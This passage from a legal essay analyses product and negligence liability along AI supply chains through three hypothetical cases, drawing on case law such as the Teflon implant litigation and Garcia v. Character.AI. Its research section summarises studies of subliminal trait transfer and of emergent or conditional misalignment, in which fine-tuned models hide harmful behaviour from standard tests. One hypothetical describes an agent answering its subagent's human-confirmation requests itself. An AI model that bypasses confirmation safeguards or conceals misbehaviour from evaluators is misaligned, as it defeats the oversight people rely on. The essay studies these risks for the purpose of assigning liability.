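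The Sydney fire shows how much that evidence can matter. The owners of two ships damaged in the fire brought their own claim, and the Privy Council decided it in their favour in 1966. This time there was evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a slight risk that the oil could catch fire. Since there was no good reason to spill it, even a slight risk was enough for liability. The owners of the wharf had been unable to argue this, because if the fire was foreseeable, their own men had been careless to go on welding.

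In an AI case, the engineer's knowledge would correspond to a developer's test results and incident reports. Courts will have to decide how similar a past incident must be to the present one. If a lab has one report of an agent breaking into a computer to finish a task, that might make every later break-in foreseeable, or only break-ins by similar agents doing similar work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects users' liability to grow as particular dangers become common knowledge, for example if agents become known for inserting security flaws into code at random. The developer in Case C would then find it harder to argue that such a flaw was unforeseeable.

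In *AI Agents & Liability*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues propose using technical research to define explicit categories of foreseeable harm, based on how autonomous, complex and adaptable a system is. A court that accepted them could avoid both extreme descriptions, and developers would know in advance what they had to guard against. But someone would have to keep the categories up to date, and a developer might argue that any harm outside them was unforeseeable.

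California's courts also need to rule on whether section 1714.46 lets X call a loss unforeseeable only because its agent acted by itself. The state has sued over the attack on Hugging Face, and Huo reports that it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That suit may not answer the question, because it is not an ordinary negligence claim.

In England, a higher court would have to choose between Lord Reid's test and Lord Denning's, or replace both, and then decide whether an AI agent's act counts as a human act. Until then, an English claimant in Case A would be safer proving that the agents' mistake was likely as well as foreseeable.

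## Whether a base model or a subagent is a component part

A supplier can also argue in its defense that it sold a sound part and somebody else built a dangerous product with it. Makers of valves, chains and plastic film have won many cases with this argument. The lab in Case B would make it about its base model, and firms Y and Z in Case A would make it about their subagents.

### Two ways to hold a supplier liable

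Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's summary of US product law, covers firms that commercially sell or distribute components. An injured person can hold such a firm liable by proving that the component was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the component was sound, the person must prove that the firm substantially participated in integrating it into the product's design, that the integration made the product defective, and that this defect caused the harm. The EU's directive would also make the maker of a defective component liable.

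The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (Drowota, 2001), a case about a factory in Memphis that made microwave ovens. Each Komatsu press on the production line had an infrared beam in front of it, and the line stopped if anything crossed the beam. But the layout put a robot in the path of the last beam, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. McArthur Davis reached into the last press to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Another company, Orii, had drawn the layout to the factory's specifications. Davis's own expert criticised the line as a whole and not the press by itself.

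The Restatement's commentary calls it "unjust and inefficient" to hold a supplier liable just because a customer used a sound part badly. The supplier would have to study a product it had no role in developing and learn enough to second-guess the firm already responsible for it. A bolt supplier, for example, would need an expert in every trade that uses bolts. An open-weight lab can make the same argument about models that others derive from its own.

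Firm Y could compare itself to Komatsu. Suppose its subagent asks a person to confirm any unusual storage order, and X's agent answers these requests itself so that the job doesn't stall. Y supplied a sound agent with a working safeguard, which X's design disabled, much as the factory's layout disabled the beam.

### Teflon in a jaw implant

Suppliers of general-purpose materials get especially strong protection. In the 1980s, a company called Vitek sold jaw-joint implants with a layer of Du Pont's Teflon film on one side. The film broke into particles, and the implants wore away the surrounding bone. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued Du Pont instead, in about 280 cases. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of Du Pont's materials.

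A federal appeals court ruled for Du Pont in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), in an opinion by Judge Bowman. Du Pont's film had many safe uses, such as pipe insulation, and Vitek had erred by putting it in a jaw. The court held that it did not matter whether Du Pont could have foreseen the danger, and that the company had no duty to warn the patients. It rejected their negligence claim for the same reasons. The patient in Case B might therefore face this defence even if she sued the lab for negligence to avoid the limits of product liability.

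Du Pont had known something about the risk. In 1967 it wrote to the hospital where Vitek's founder, Charles Homsy, then worked. It warned that it had not done the long-term tests necessary for medical use, and that Teflon implants had worn badly in published studies. Homsy replied that later research had solved the problem. Judge Heaney, who dissented, would have let a jury decide what Du Pont knew. He thought that a supplier should not escape liability if it knows how a customer will use its product and that this use is dangerous whatever the design.

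If the software firm's table confused pounds with kilograms, the Teflon decision gives the lab a strong defence, because its model was sound when it left the lab. But the model might already have recommended dangerous doses when the lab released it. The appeals court reasoned that if Du Pont had designed the film differently, it "simply would not have been FEP film". A language model is easier to change. The lab could train it to refuse questions about doses, or to answer them correctly, and it would remain almost as useful for writing letters or code. A claimant can therefore point to a better design of the same model, which the implant patients could not do with Teflon.

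The lab's knowledge would also matter more to some judges than to others. Suppose the lab found in tests that the model gave dangerous doses, told users in its licence not to rely on the model for medicine, and then learned that the software firm was building a dosing tool. The majority's reasoning favours the lab because the licence resembles Du Pont's letter, while Heaney's reasoning favours the patient.

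Although Du Pont had a winning defence, it told Vitek in November 1989 that it would stop supplying Teflon because of concerns about lawsuits. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets most suppliers of implant materials leave such lawsuits early. Fear of lawsuits could similarly lead AI labs to stop publishing model weights.

### Relying on an expert customer

The trial judge in the Teflon litigation also accepted the sophisticated-buyer defence, under which a supplier can satisfy its duty to warn by relying on a knowledgeable customer. The judge held that Du Pont had done enough by making sure that Vitek understood the risks. The appeals court did not need to rule on this defence.

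California's version comes from *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about a supplier of raw asbestos. A supplier must either adequately warn its buyer or know that the buyer is or should be aware of the particular danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn people further down the chain. The supplier in *Webb* lost because it could not show that the evidence required a ruling in its favour.

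The defence would be hard to use in Case B. The software firm may know a lot about models but little about doses, and the clinic the reverse. The lab could publish its warnings in a model card, which describes a model's limits, but the distilling firm might read only the card for the fine-tuned model. A lab that lets anyone download its weights often does not know its customers, so it can hardly claim to have relied on their expertise.

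In Case A, Y might put a warning in the description that other agents read before they call its subagent. X's agent would process the warning, but people at X might never see it. A court would have to decide whether Y had warned X. Gervais and Nay suggest treating an agent's knowledge as its company's, which would help Y. But even an adequate warning would not excuse a defective design.

### When the material itself causes the injury

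The component-parts doctrine protects suppliers only when the harm comes from a finished product. Flavio Ramos worked for decades around molten metal, plaster, sand and limestone in a foundry, and developed a serious lung disease. He sued the firms that had sold these materials to the foundry, alleging that the fumes and dust had caused his disease. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not protect the suppliers, because Ramos alleged that he was harmed by using the materials as they intended, rather than by a finished metal part.

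To recover from the suppliers, Ramos still had to prove a defective design or an inadequate warning, and the suppliers could still argue that they had relied on the foundry to warn its workers.

If the clinic in Case B had used the lab's model as released, the lab would be in the suppliers' position, because nobody would have turned the model into a different product. After fine-tuning and distillation, the lab has a better argument against liability, but only for faults that those steps introduced. Fischer (2002) cites an older Restatement's example of raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic, whose supplier would be liable for the poisoning. If the lab's model had a dangerous error about a drug and the error survived both steps, the patient could argue that the lab is liable in the same way.

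The same distinction applies to Case C. A library for reading sensors should check for impossible readings, so one that doesn't is arguably defective in itself. The waterfall formula from a video game is more like Teflon, since it works well in games and someone else used it in a pump.

In Case C, if a software company ran the coding agent and sold the library, that company is the library's supplier. The coding agent's developer is closer to the maker of a machine tool that produced a faulty part. A claimant suing the developer would need to show that the coding agent was defective, and one faulty library might be weak evidence of that.

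### Parts that somebody else added

The opposite problem arises when people blame a manufacturer for parts it did not supply. The customers in Case A could argue that X built an agent to work with outside agents and should be liable for the ones it brought in.

In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that Crane and Warren, which sold valves and pumps to the US Navy during the Second World War, were not liable for the death of Patrick O'Neil. O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967, and died about 40 years later of a cancer caused by asbestos. The Navy had covered the equipment with asbestos insulation from other companies. It had also long since replaced the asbestos seals that originally came inside the equipment, and there was no evidence that Crane or Warren had made the replacement seals. The court held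 that a manufacturer is responsible for harm from another firm's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it "participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use". It was not enough that the valves and pumps were compatible with asbestos.

The US Supreme Court took a broader view in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), which also involved navy equipment and asbestos. The equipment in that case needed asbestos to work as intended, although its makers had delivered much of it without any. The Court considered three rules:

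| Rule | When the equipment maker has a duty to warn | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | It could foresee that somebody would add a dangerous part | Rejected as too broad |
| Bare-metal defence | Never, if it did not make, sell or install the part | Rejected as too narrow |
| Required part | The equipment needs the part, and the maker has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous and no reason to think users will realise this | Adopted |

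The Court said the third rule also covers a maker that directs the customer to add the part, sells equipment containing a part that it knows will need a similar replacement, or sells equipment that is useless without the part. Three justices dissented and would have kept the bare-metal defence. The majority limited its rule to maritime law, which has traditionally given sailors special protection, so the rule would not bind a court in Case A.

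X's agent finds and hires outside agents rather than just accepting them, so it is hard for X to rely on *O'Neil*'s point about compatibility. If X's agent can't book storage without outside help, X also resembles the equipment makers in *DeVries*. But *DeVries* imposes only a duty to warn. X might satisfy that duty with a clear notice beside the setting that allows outside agents, and the customers who own the stock would never see it.

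Software updates also make these cases relevant to Case C. Suppose the pump's software automatically downloads new versions of the library, and a different firm's agent introduced the fault in a later version. The firm that supplied the first version could argue that its part was no longer in the pump, like the original seals on O'Neil's ship. The pump's manufacturer is in a weaker position because it knew its software would keep replacing the library.

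### Copies that contain nothing of the original

The patient in Case B may find it as hard under American law as under the EU's directive to argue that the fine-tuned model is a component of the distilled one. She might instead look for a rule about copying.

The leading case is *T.H. v. Novartis*. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Brand-name drug maker owes duty to warn generic drug maker's customers* (2026), a pregnant woman took a generic version of Novartis's drug Brethine to suppress early labour. Her children later had developmental delays and autism, and they sued Novartis for failing to warn of the risk to an unborn child's brain. Novartis had not made the pills and had sold its rights to the drug years before the injury. The California Supreme Court let the claim proceed at an early stage, before anyone had proved that the drug caused the children's conditions.

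Federal drug law was central to the result. Midpage's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals* explains that a brand-name company can strengthen its own warnings, but a generic manufacturer must use the brand-name company's warnings. A mistake in the brand-name label therefore appears on every generic label, and only the brand-name company can correct it on its own initiative.

The justices agreed unanimously on that duty but split 4–3 on whether it covered a former owner, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *California Supreme Court Recognizes “Innovator Liability”*. Citeline's *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale* reports that the injuries came six years after Novartis transferred its rights, and that the dissent warned of "liability in perpetuity". *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (Agneshwar and Wiesner, 2018) states that nearly every other court to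 consider these theories had rejected them.

The precedent does not help the patient much. No law made the distilling firm copy the fine-tuned model's answers, and the firm could have tested and corrected those answers before selling its own model. The agent that copied the library in Case C was equally free to change it. The precedent would be more relevant if a regulator required every dosing model to reproduce the answers of one approved model, because only the firm that controlled the approved model could then correct a mistake.

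*T.H.* is more useful against a developer that has sold or abandoned a product. If a lab released a model with an inadequate warning and then sold its AI business, a claimant in California could cite the case to argue that the sale did not end the lab's liability for that warning.

### Google and Character.AI

The component-parts doctrine has already come up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the lawsuit over the boy who had grown attached to a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whether her claims could proceed.

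Garcia alleged that Character's founders had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA, which Google refused to release to the public on safety grounds. They left in November 2021 to start Character. According to her complaint, the model underlying their chatbots "was invented and initially built at Google". From May 2023, Google supplied the cloud services and specialised chips that ran Character's model. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license that model and rehired the founders.

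Judge Anne Conway first rejected any claim by Garcia that Google had supplied a component merely because Character used technology similar to what Google had made public. Conway cited an earlier Florida case in which a generic manufacturer had copied a brand-name drug's label, and the judge had refused to treat the label as a component that the brand-name companies supplied.

But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character's product. On substantial participation, Conway relied on the allegation that without Google's chips there "wouldn't be a product". Garcia alleged that building such a human-like model into the app had made it defective and caused her son's death. Conway held that these allegations were enough for the claim against Google to continue.

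The point about chips is the weakest part of the ruling. Under the Restatement's commentary, technical services or advice about a component do not by themselves amount to substantial participation. A firm can supply the computing power that runs a chatbot without having any say in how the chatbot treats a child. The alleged contribution to the product's design is a better reason, although Garcia would have had to prove it.

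Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, fears that the ruling could make any company liable if it lets others build on its language model. Conway's reasoning is narrower, because it excludes technology that a company has merely made public and depends on an unusually close relationship between Google and Character. A lab that publishes weights supplies more than an idea, since the software firm builds the weights into its product, but the lab does not usually help design that product. Goldman's concern is stronger as applied to legal costs, because a claimant who can allege close cooperation may get past the first stage and force a lab into expensive litigation.

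Conway also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. On this view, the patient in Case B should base the claim on the dosing tool's lack of a maximum-dose check rather than on the wrong number, which a court might treat as information. Goldman calls the distinction "illusory", since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

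Garcia's allegations never went to trial. When she ruled, Conway had to assume that they were true. Google disputed them, and a spokesperson said that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). The companies' settlement in January 2026 also covered cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, and its terms were not disclosed, AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reports. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and it leaves open whether a base model can be defective in itself.

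### Parts that choose one another

In most of these cases, a person decided which parts went together. Homsy chose Teflon, the Navy specified asbestos, and Orii drew the layout of the presses. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine assumes components are "static and predetermined", while AI agents select one another during a job. To apply the doctrine in Case A, a court might have to call X the assembler of a product whose parts X never specified.

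Her objection undermines the main reason for protecting suppliers. The Restatement's commentary assumes that some other business is already responsible for the finished product. If no business is, protecting Y and Z could leave the customers with nobody to sue. Timing is also a problem, because courts normally ask whether a product was defective when its seller distributed it, and the combination of agents in Case A did not exist until the job was under way.

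One reply is that X did design how its agent chooses other agents, and that design was fixed before the sale. Suppose X sold every buyer an agent that compares prices but never checks whether a storage agent can book a refrigerated building. The owners of the frozen food could argue that this design was defective from the start and that X could easily have added the check. They would not have to show that X had ever heard of Y or Z.

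*O'Neil* and *DeVries* give this reply some support, since both courts were willing to consider a manufacturer's responsibility for parts that others added later. But the Navy's asbestos was a familiar material with a known purpose, whereas X's agent may hire an agent that did not exist when X released its own. It would be reasonable to make X check for known problems, such as storage without cooling, but X could not check for every way future agents might interact.

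The same reasoning would make Y an assembler too, because its subagent chose Z's. Similarly, a manufacturer may build an engine from other firms' parts and sell it to a carmaker. The reply fails if the agents cooperate as equals, because there is then no finished product for the parts to belong to. It also fails if X's selection process was reasonable and every agent was sound. Section 5 would then make nobody liable, and the customers would have to rely on negligence or on a new rule for chains of agents.

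Unlike a valve, an agent can also adapt to a job. Suppose X's agent describes the warehouse to Y's subagent, which writes a new booking program for that job. Under the Restatement's commentary, a supplier may be a substantial participant if the assembler invites it to design a component specifically for the finished product. Y would argue that its subagent only followed a buyer's specifications, which the commentary does not count as substantial participation. That argument would be stronger if X's agent had dictated the details than if it had left them to Y's subagent.

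### Which suppliers are substantial participants

The commentary gives some further guidance. A supplier may participate substantially by helping to modify the finished product so that its component fits, or by playing a large role in deciding which component to use. In the Teflon case, Bowman also listed suppliers that had designed a part for a particular use or had exercised some control over the final design. In the three chains, the distinction might look like this:

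| Supplier | Probably a substantial participant if it | Probably not if it only |
|---|---|---|
| The lab in Case B | helps the software firm choose medical training data and set dose limits | publishes weights and a manual |
| Firm Y in Case A | helps X design how its agent will use Y's subagent in warehouses | lists a storage agent that any other agent can call |
| The library's supplier in Case C | adapts the library to the pump's control system | answers a question about how the library reads sensors |

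Many real arrangements fall in between. A lab may let customers upload their own data, fine-tune its model on its servers and run the result for them. If the customer makes all the choices, the lab mainly provides a technical service, and the commentary favours the lab. Conway's reliance on Google's chips weighs against the lab. The lab's position gets worse if its staff recommend training data or approve the finished model for medical use.

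This test may discourage labs from helping their customers with safety. A lab that sends engineers to work on the clinic's dosing tool may count as a participant in its design and lose its protection, which it would keep by ignoring the clinic. The exception for technical advice only reduces the problem, because advice on making a product safer often changes the design. Courts could protect a lab that only tests the tool and reports its findings, and reserve liability for one that also helps decide what the clinic will use.

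## Whether harm can be traced back through the chain

The component-parts doctrine protects the lab in Case B only if its model was sound when the lab released it. To overcome that defence, the patient must show that the fault was already in the lab's model and that it survived two more rounds of training at other firms. Researchers have begun to measure how faults pass from a model to those derived from it, and how often an investigator can find the source of a failure.

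### Traits that survive filtering

Many faults that pass from one model to another are visible in the training text. If the fine-tuned model recommends ten times the right dose and the distilling firm trains its small model on those answers, the small model learns the mistake from text that anyone at the firm could have read. The firm would struggle to show that it had been careful. However, reading the training text does not catch every fault.

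In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experiment's design and reports a replication of part of it. The experimenters give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They throw away any output that refers to the trait. Then they fine-tune a "student", a copy of the teacher's base model, on the remaining numbers. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the trait.

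In the original experiments, one student went from naming the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time to about 60%. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student. After training on filtered reasoning from a teacher with bad behaviour, a student gave hostile or dangerous answers about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control students.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect but found that its strength varied between models. One student model based on Alibaba's Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for its control. Ministral, a European model of similar size, showed almost no effect.

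The effect can occur when teacher and student don't share a base model, but it is much weaker. Cloud and colleagues explained mathematically why a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher tends to become more like the teacher in general when it learns to imitate it on any data. Their attempts to pass traits between unrelated models mostly failed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students came to favour the target animal more than any control student did, and their median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, and their median increase was 0.8 points.

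Researchers also disagree about how much the training method matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect vanished in their experiments when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it after full training, but in a much smaller model. An expert witness would need to test the models in the lawsuit, because this research's general results could support either side.

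A trait can also last through many generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started from the same base model each time and trained ten models in a row, each on filtered numbers generated by the one before it. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% by the tenth generation. When the researchers removed the standing instructions used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait. A distilling firm could therefore test a model, find nothing wrong, and sell it to a clinic whose own instructions bring the trait out.

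These findings are of limited help to the patient in Case B. The clinic's model is smaller than its teacher, so the two probably have different base models, and Tang and colleagues found only weak transfer between models of different sizes. The experiments also passed on traits such as a fondness for owls, and none passed on a specific factual mistake such as an error about one drug. If a hidden trait did reach the small model, the evidence would count against whoever gave the teacher that trait, which could be the software firm, or the lab if its original model already had it. The distilling firm could fairly say that it had checked its data and found nothing that looked wrong.

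### Faults that fine-tuning creates

Other experiments suggest that the modifier may be the source of the harm. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause broad bad behaviour, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not to warn the user about them. The model then began giving hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code.

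*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching. Those controls matter for liability because they suggest that the cause was the content of the new training data, which the modifier chooses.

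Emergent misalignment does not occur in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure-code training made behaviour worse in all four model families it tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. The original developer's choice of model therefore affects the risk too, but the modifier can often avoid the problem by stopping training earlier. This would have worked in five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the problem, while keeping at least 90% of the skill the training was meant to teach. A court applying Learned Hand's test might well call it careless to skip such an easy precaution.

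A modifier could reply that its model had passed the usual tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how a misaligned model could pass them. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when they told it to put its answers into a code template that resembled the insecure training examples. The earlier control, which used the educational version of the data, was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because GPT-4.1 trained on that version could misbehave if the questions contained cues from the training.

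Before this work appeared in April 2026, a modifier could reasonably have relied on standard tests. That choice would be harder to defend now, at least for a firm that knows its data contains bad examples. The software firm in Case B should test with questions phrased like its own training records as well as generic ones.

Harmless training data can weaken safeguards too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Rim and colleagues, who found that benign fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in ordinary dense models. In Case B, this evidence could count against both firms. The lab's weak safeguard and the software firm's training are both factual causes of the overdose if either a stronger safeguard or gentler fine-tuning would have prevented it on its own.

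### Faults in code

In Case C the fault is in code that people can still read, so an engineer can open the library two years later and see that it never checks for impossible sensor readings. Finding out who or what wrote the code is harder, since many coding agents leave no mark on their work.

Coding agents do write flawed code. The security company Veracode reported in 2025 that more than 100 language models had introduced a security flaw in 45% of its coding tests. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about today's agents, but the same method could help a claimant. If the developer still has the version of the agent that wrote the library, an expert could give it the same task 500 times. If the agent left out the check in 300 of them, that would be much better evidence that it is defective than one bad library.

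The agent's developer might answer that somebody had modified the agent, which is plausible because models pick up bad coding habits quickly. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, a DeepSeek model had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding habit after eight training steps, or about 1,000 examples. An expert could also run the task on the unmodified agent. If it nearly always included the check, the fault probably came from the modifier.

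### Finding the agent that failed

Case A involves a single job, and the evidence is a record of what the agents said and did. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the mistake in such a record. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first widely used test, Who&When, from 184 failures by 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total deciding which agent caused each failure and at which step. They marked between 15% and 30% of their answers as uncertain and settled those by discussion.

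Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is close to the legal test for factual cause, but the earliest cause has no priority in law. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it did not. Suppose Z's agent books an uncooled building and Y's subagent, which should check bookings, approves it. The error would be assigned to Z's agent under Who&When's definition and to Y's subagent under Chen and colleagues' rule. A court could hold both firms liable, so an expert who reports only one "responsible agent" is making a choice that belongs to the judge or jury.

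AI systems are getting better at tracing failures to their source, but they still make many mistakes. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used the older GPT-4o with EMFA, a method that traces how an error spreads and then tests whether fixing each suspect step would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues built a second test, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with fuller records. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures from much longer jobs, averaging 156 steps.

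| Test | Method | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all failures | Best result on each measure in the original study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% |
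| TraceElephant | AI investigator with full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Best of six methods | 51.1% | 24.1% |

In Case A, the column for the correct agent matters more at the start of a lawsuit, because each agent belongs to a different firm and the customers need to know whom to sue. Later, they need the exact step to prove what that firm should have done differently. Even the 51.1% on LongRCA Bench is less impressive than it looks, because always naming the role that fails most often in each kind of job would score 40.3%.

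Better methods may come fairly soon. Zheng and colleagues found that models' internal activity contains more information about the faulty step than their answers do. With a small Qwen model, a simple statistical method applied to that activity identified the exact step in 47.6% of the automatically built cases, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt.

Human experts do not provide a firm standard either. When two annotators for LongRCA Bench examined the same failure, they agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that had contributed to each of 289 failures, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one expert thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another thought it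 was fine to start by writing code. The researchers conclude that many failures have no single true cause. In a dispute, honest experts hired by X, Y and Z could therefore give three different answers.

High scores on such tests can also mislead. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting a known error into successful runs (*ReCast*, 2026). In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that a simple word-counting program, reading each step alone, could pick the faulty step 95% to 100% of the time in two of Who&When Pro's agent systems. They also trained AI judges on one system's failures and found that the judges scored almost perfectly, but that accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when they added some ordinary reasoning after the error.

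US federal judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). A tool that names the wrong agent in a fifth to a half of cases would face a serious objection. A human expert could still use the tool to decide where to look, then explain the failure from the records.

Fuller records make failures much easier to trace. Chen and colleagues hid the agents' inputs and settings, leaving the investigator with little more than each agent's output. Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the responsible agent, and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step that went wrong. They estimate that at least 21% of the original Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone. Being able to rerun the job raised step accuracy to 33%. These results are good evidence for the proposed duties to log each handover.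 In Case A, though, X may hold only the outputs that Y sent back, while the inputs are on Y's and Z's computers. Agents' own records of what they did may also be unreliable.

### Linking a model to its ancestor

The patient in Case B has a different problem if the distilling firm does not say where its model came from. Provenance tests try to establish this from the outside. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. The tester gives many random prompts to the suspected parent and the suspected descendant, counts how often their outputs match, and then repeats this with control models unrelated to the parent.

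Suppose the software firm's model gives the same next word as the lab's on 620 of 1,000 prompts, while unrelated models match the lab's on 400 to 450. The excess would be strong evidence that the firm's model was derived from the lab's. The comparison with unrelated models is necessary because all language models agree on some words, so no fixed percentage of matches proves descent. If the firm's model matched on only 440 prompts, the result wouldn't show whether it was derived from the lab's, because heavy fine-tuning could have hidden the relationship.

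Distillation is harder to detect this way because a student that started from another base model may resemble that base more than it resembles its teacher. A developer could prepare for this by watermarking its model's outputs, which means slightly favouring certain words in a secret pattern. Vo and colleagues cite work by Sander and colleagues showing that a watermark can leave traces in a student trained on the marked text, although finding them takes a specially designed test. But a lab that publishes its model's weights cannot make other people keep the watermark on.

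Even if the lab admits that the clinic's model descends from its own, the patient still has to show that the lab's model had the error. She could test this fairly simply by putting the same dosing questions to all three models. If the lab's model gives the right dose and the software firm's gives the wrong one, the error almost certainly arose during fine-tuning. If all three give the same odd answer, the error probably began at the lab.

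This comparison makes Case B easier to investigate than Case A, where the agents may never meet in the same circumstances again. The comparison is possible only while the old models are available. Open weights usually remain available because so many people have copies, but a company can withdraw models that run only on its servers. When van der Weijden and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2025 experiments, OpenAI had withdrawn the service for fine-tuning the GPT-4 models that the original team had used. A claimant in Case C, two years after a coding agent wrote the library, could easily have the same problem.

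### How doubt adds up

In a civil case in the US or England, the claimant has to show that her account is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. Long chains make this hard even when the evidence for each step is good. For the lab in Case B to be liable, suppose four things must be true:

1. The lab's model had the dosing fault when the lab released it.
2. The fault survived fine-tuning.
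3. It survived distillation.
4. The wrong dose, and not the patient's illness, caused the injury.

Suppose each is 80% likely and they are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others. The probability that the first three are all true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%, which is barely enough. The fourth brings it down to

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4096

or about 41%, and the claim against the lab fails. The patient's claim against the distilling firm is much stronger, because anyone can check that the small model gives the wrong dose, which leaves only the 80% question about the injury. Distance from the victim therefore protects the original developer even when no single step is very doubtful.

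The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the same uncertainty lies behind all four doubts, the probability that all four propositions are true could be as high as 80%. If the doubts never overlap, it could be as low as 20%. One good test can also settle several questions at once. If all three models give the same unusual wrong dose, an expert might put the probability that the first three propositions are all true at 95%. The claim against the lab then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%.

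Judges and juries do not normally multiply probabilities. American judges usually tell juries that they must find each element of the claim more likely than not. A juror who considered the four propositions one at a time would accept all of them, and the lab would lose, so the lab's lawyers would have every reason to show the jury the multiplication. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this conflict between the jury instructions and the arithmetic since at least the 1970s.

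### When both suspects were careless

Courts have sometimes helped claimants who cannot show which defendant caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Each man was about 50% likely to be the cause, so under the normal rule the victim would have lost against both. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable.

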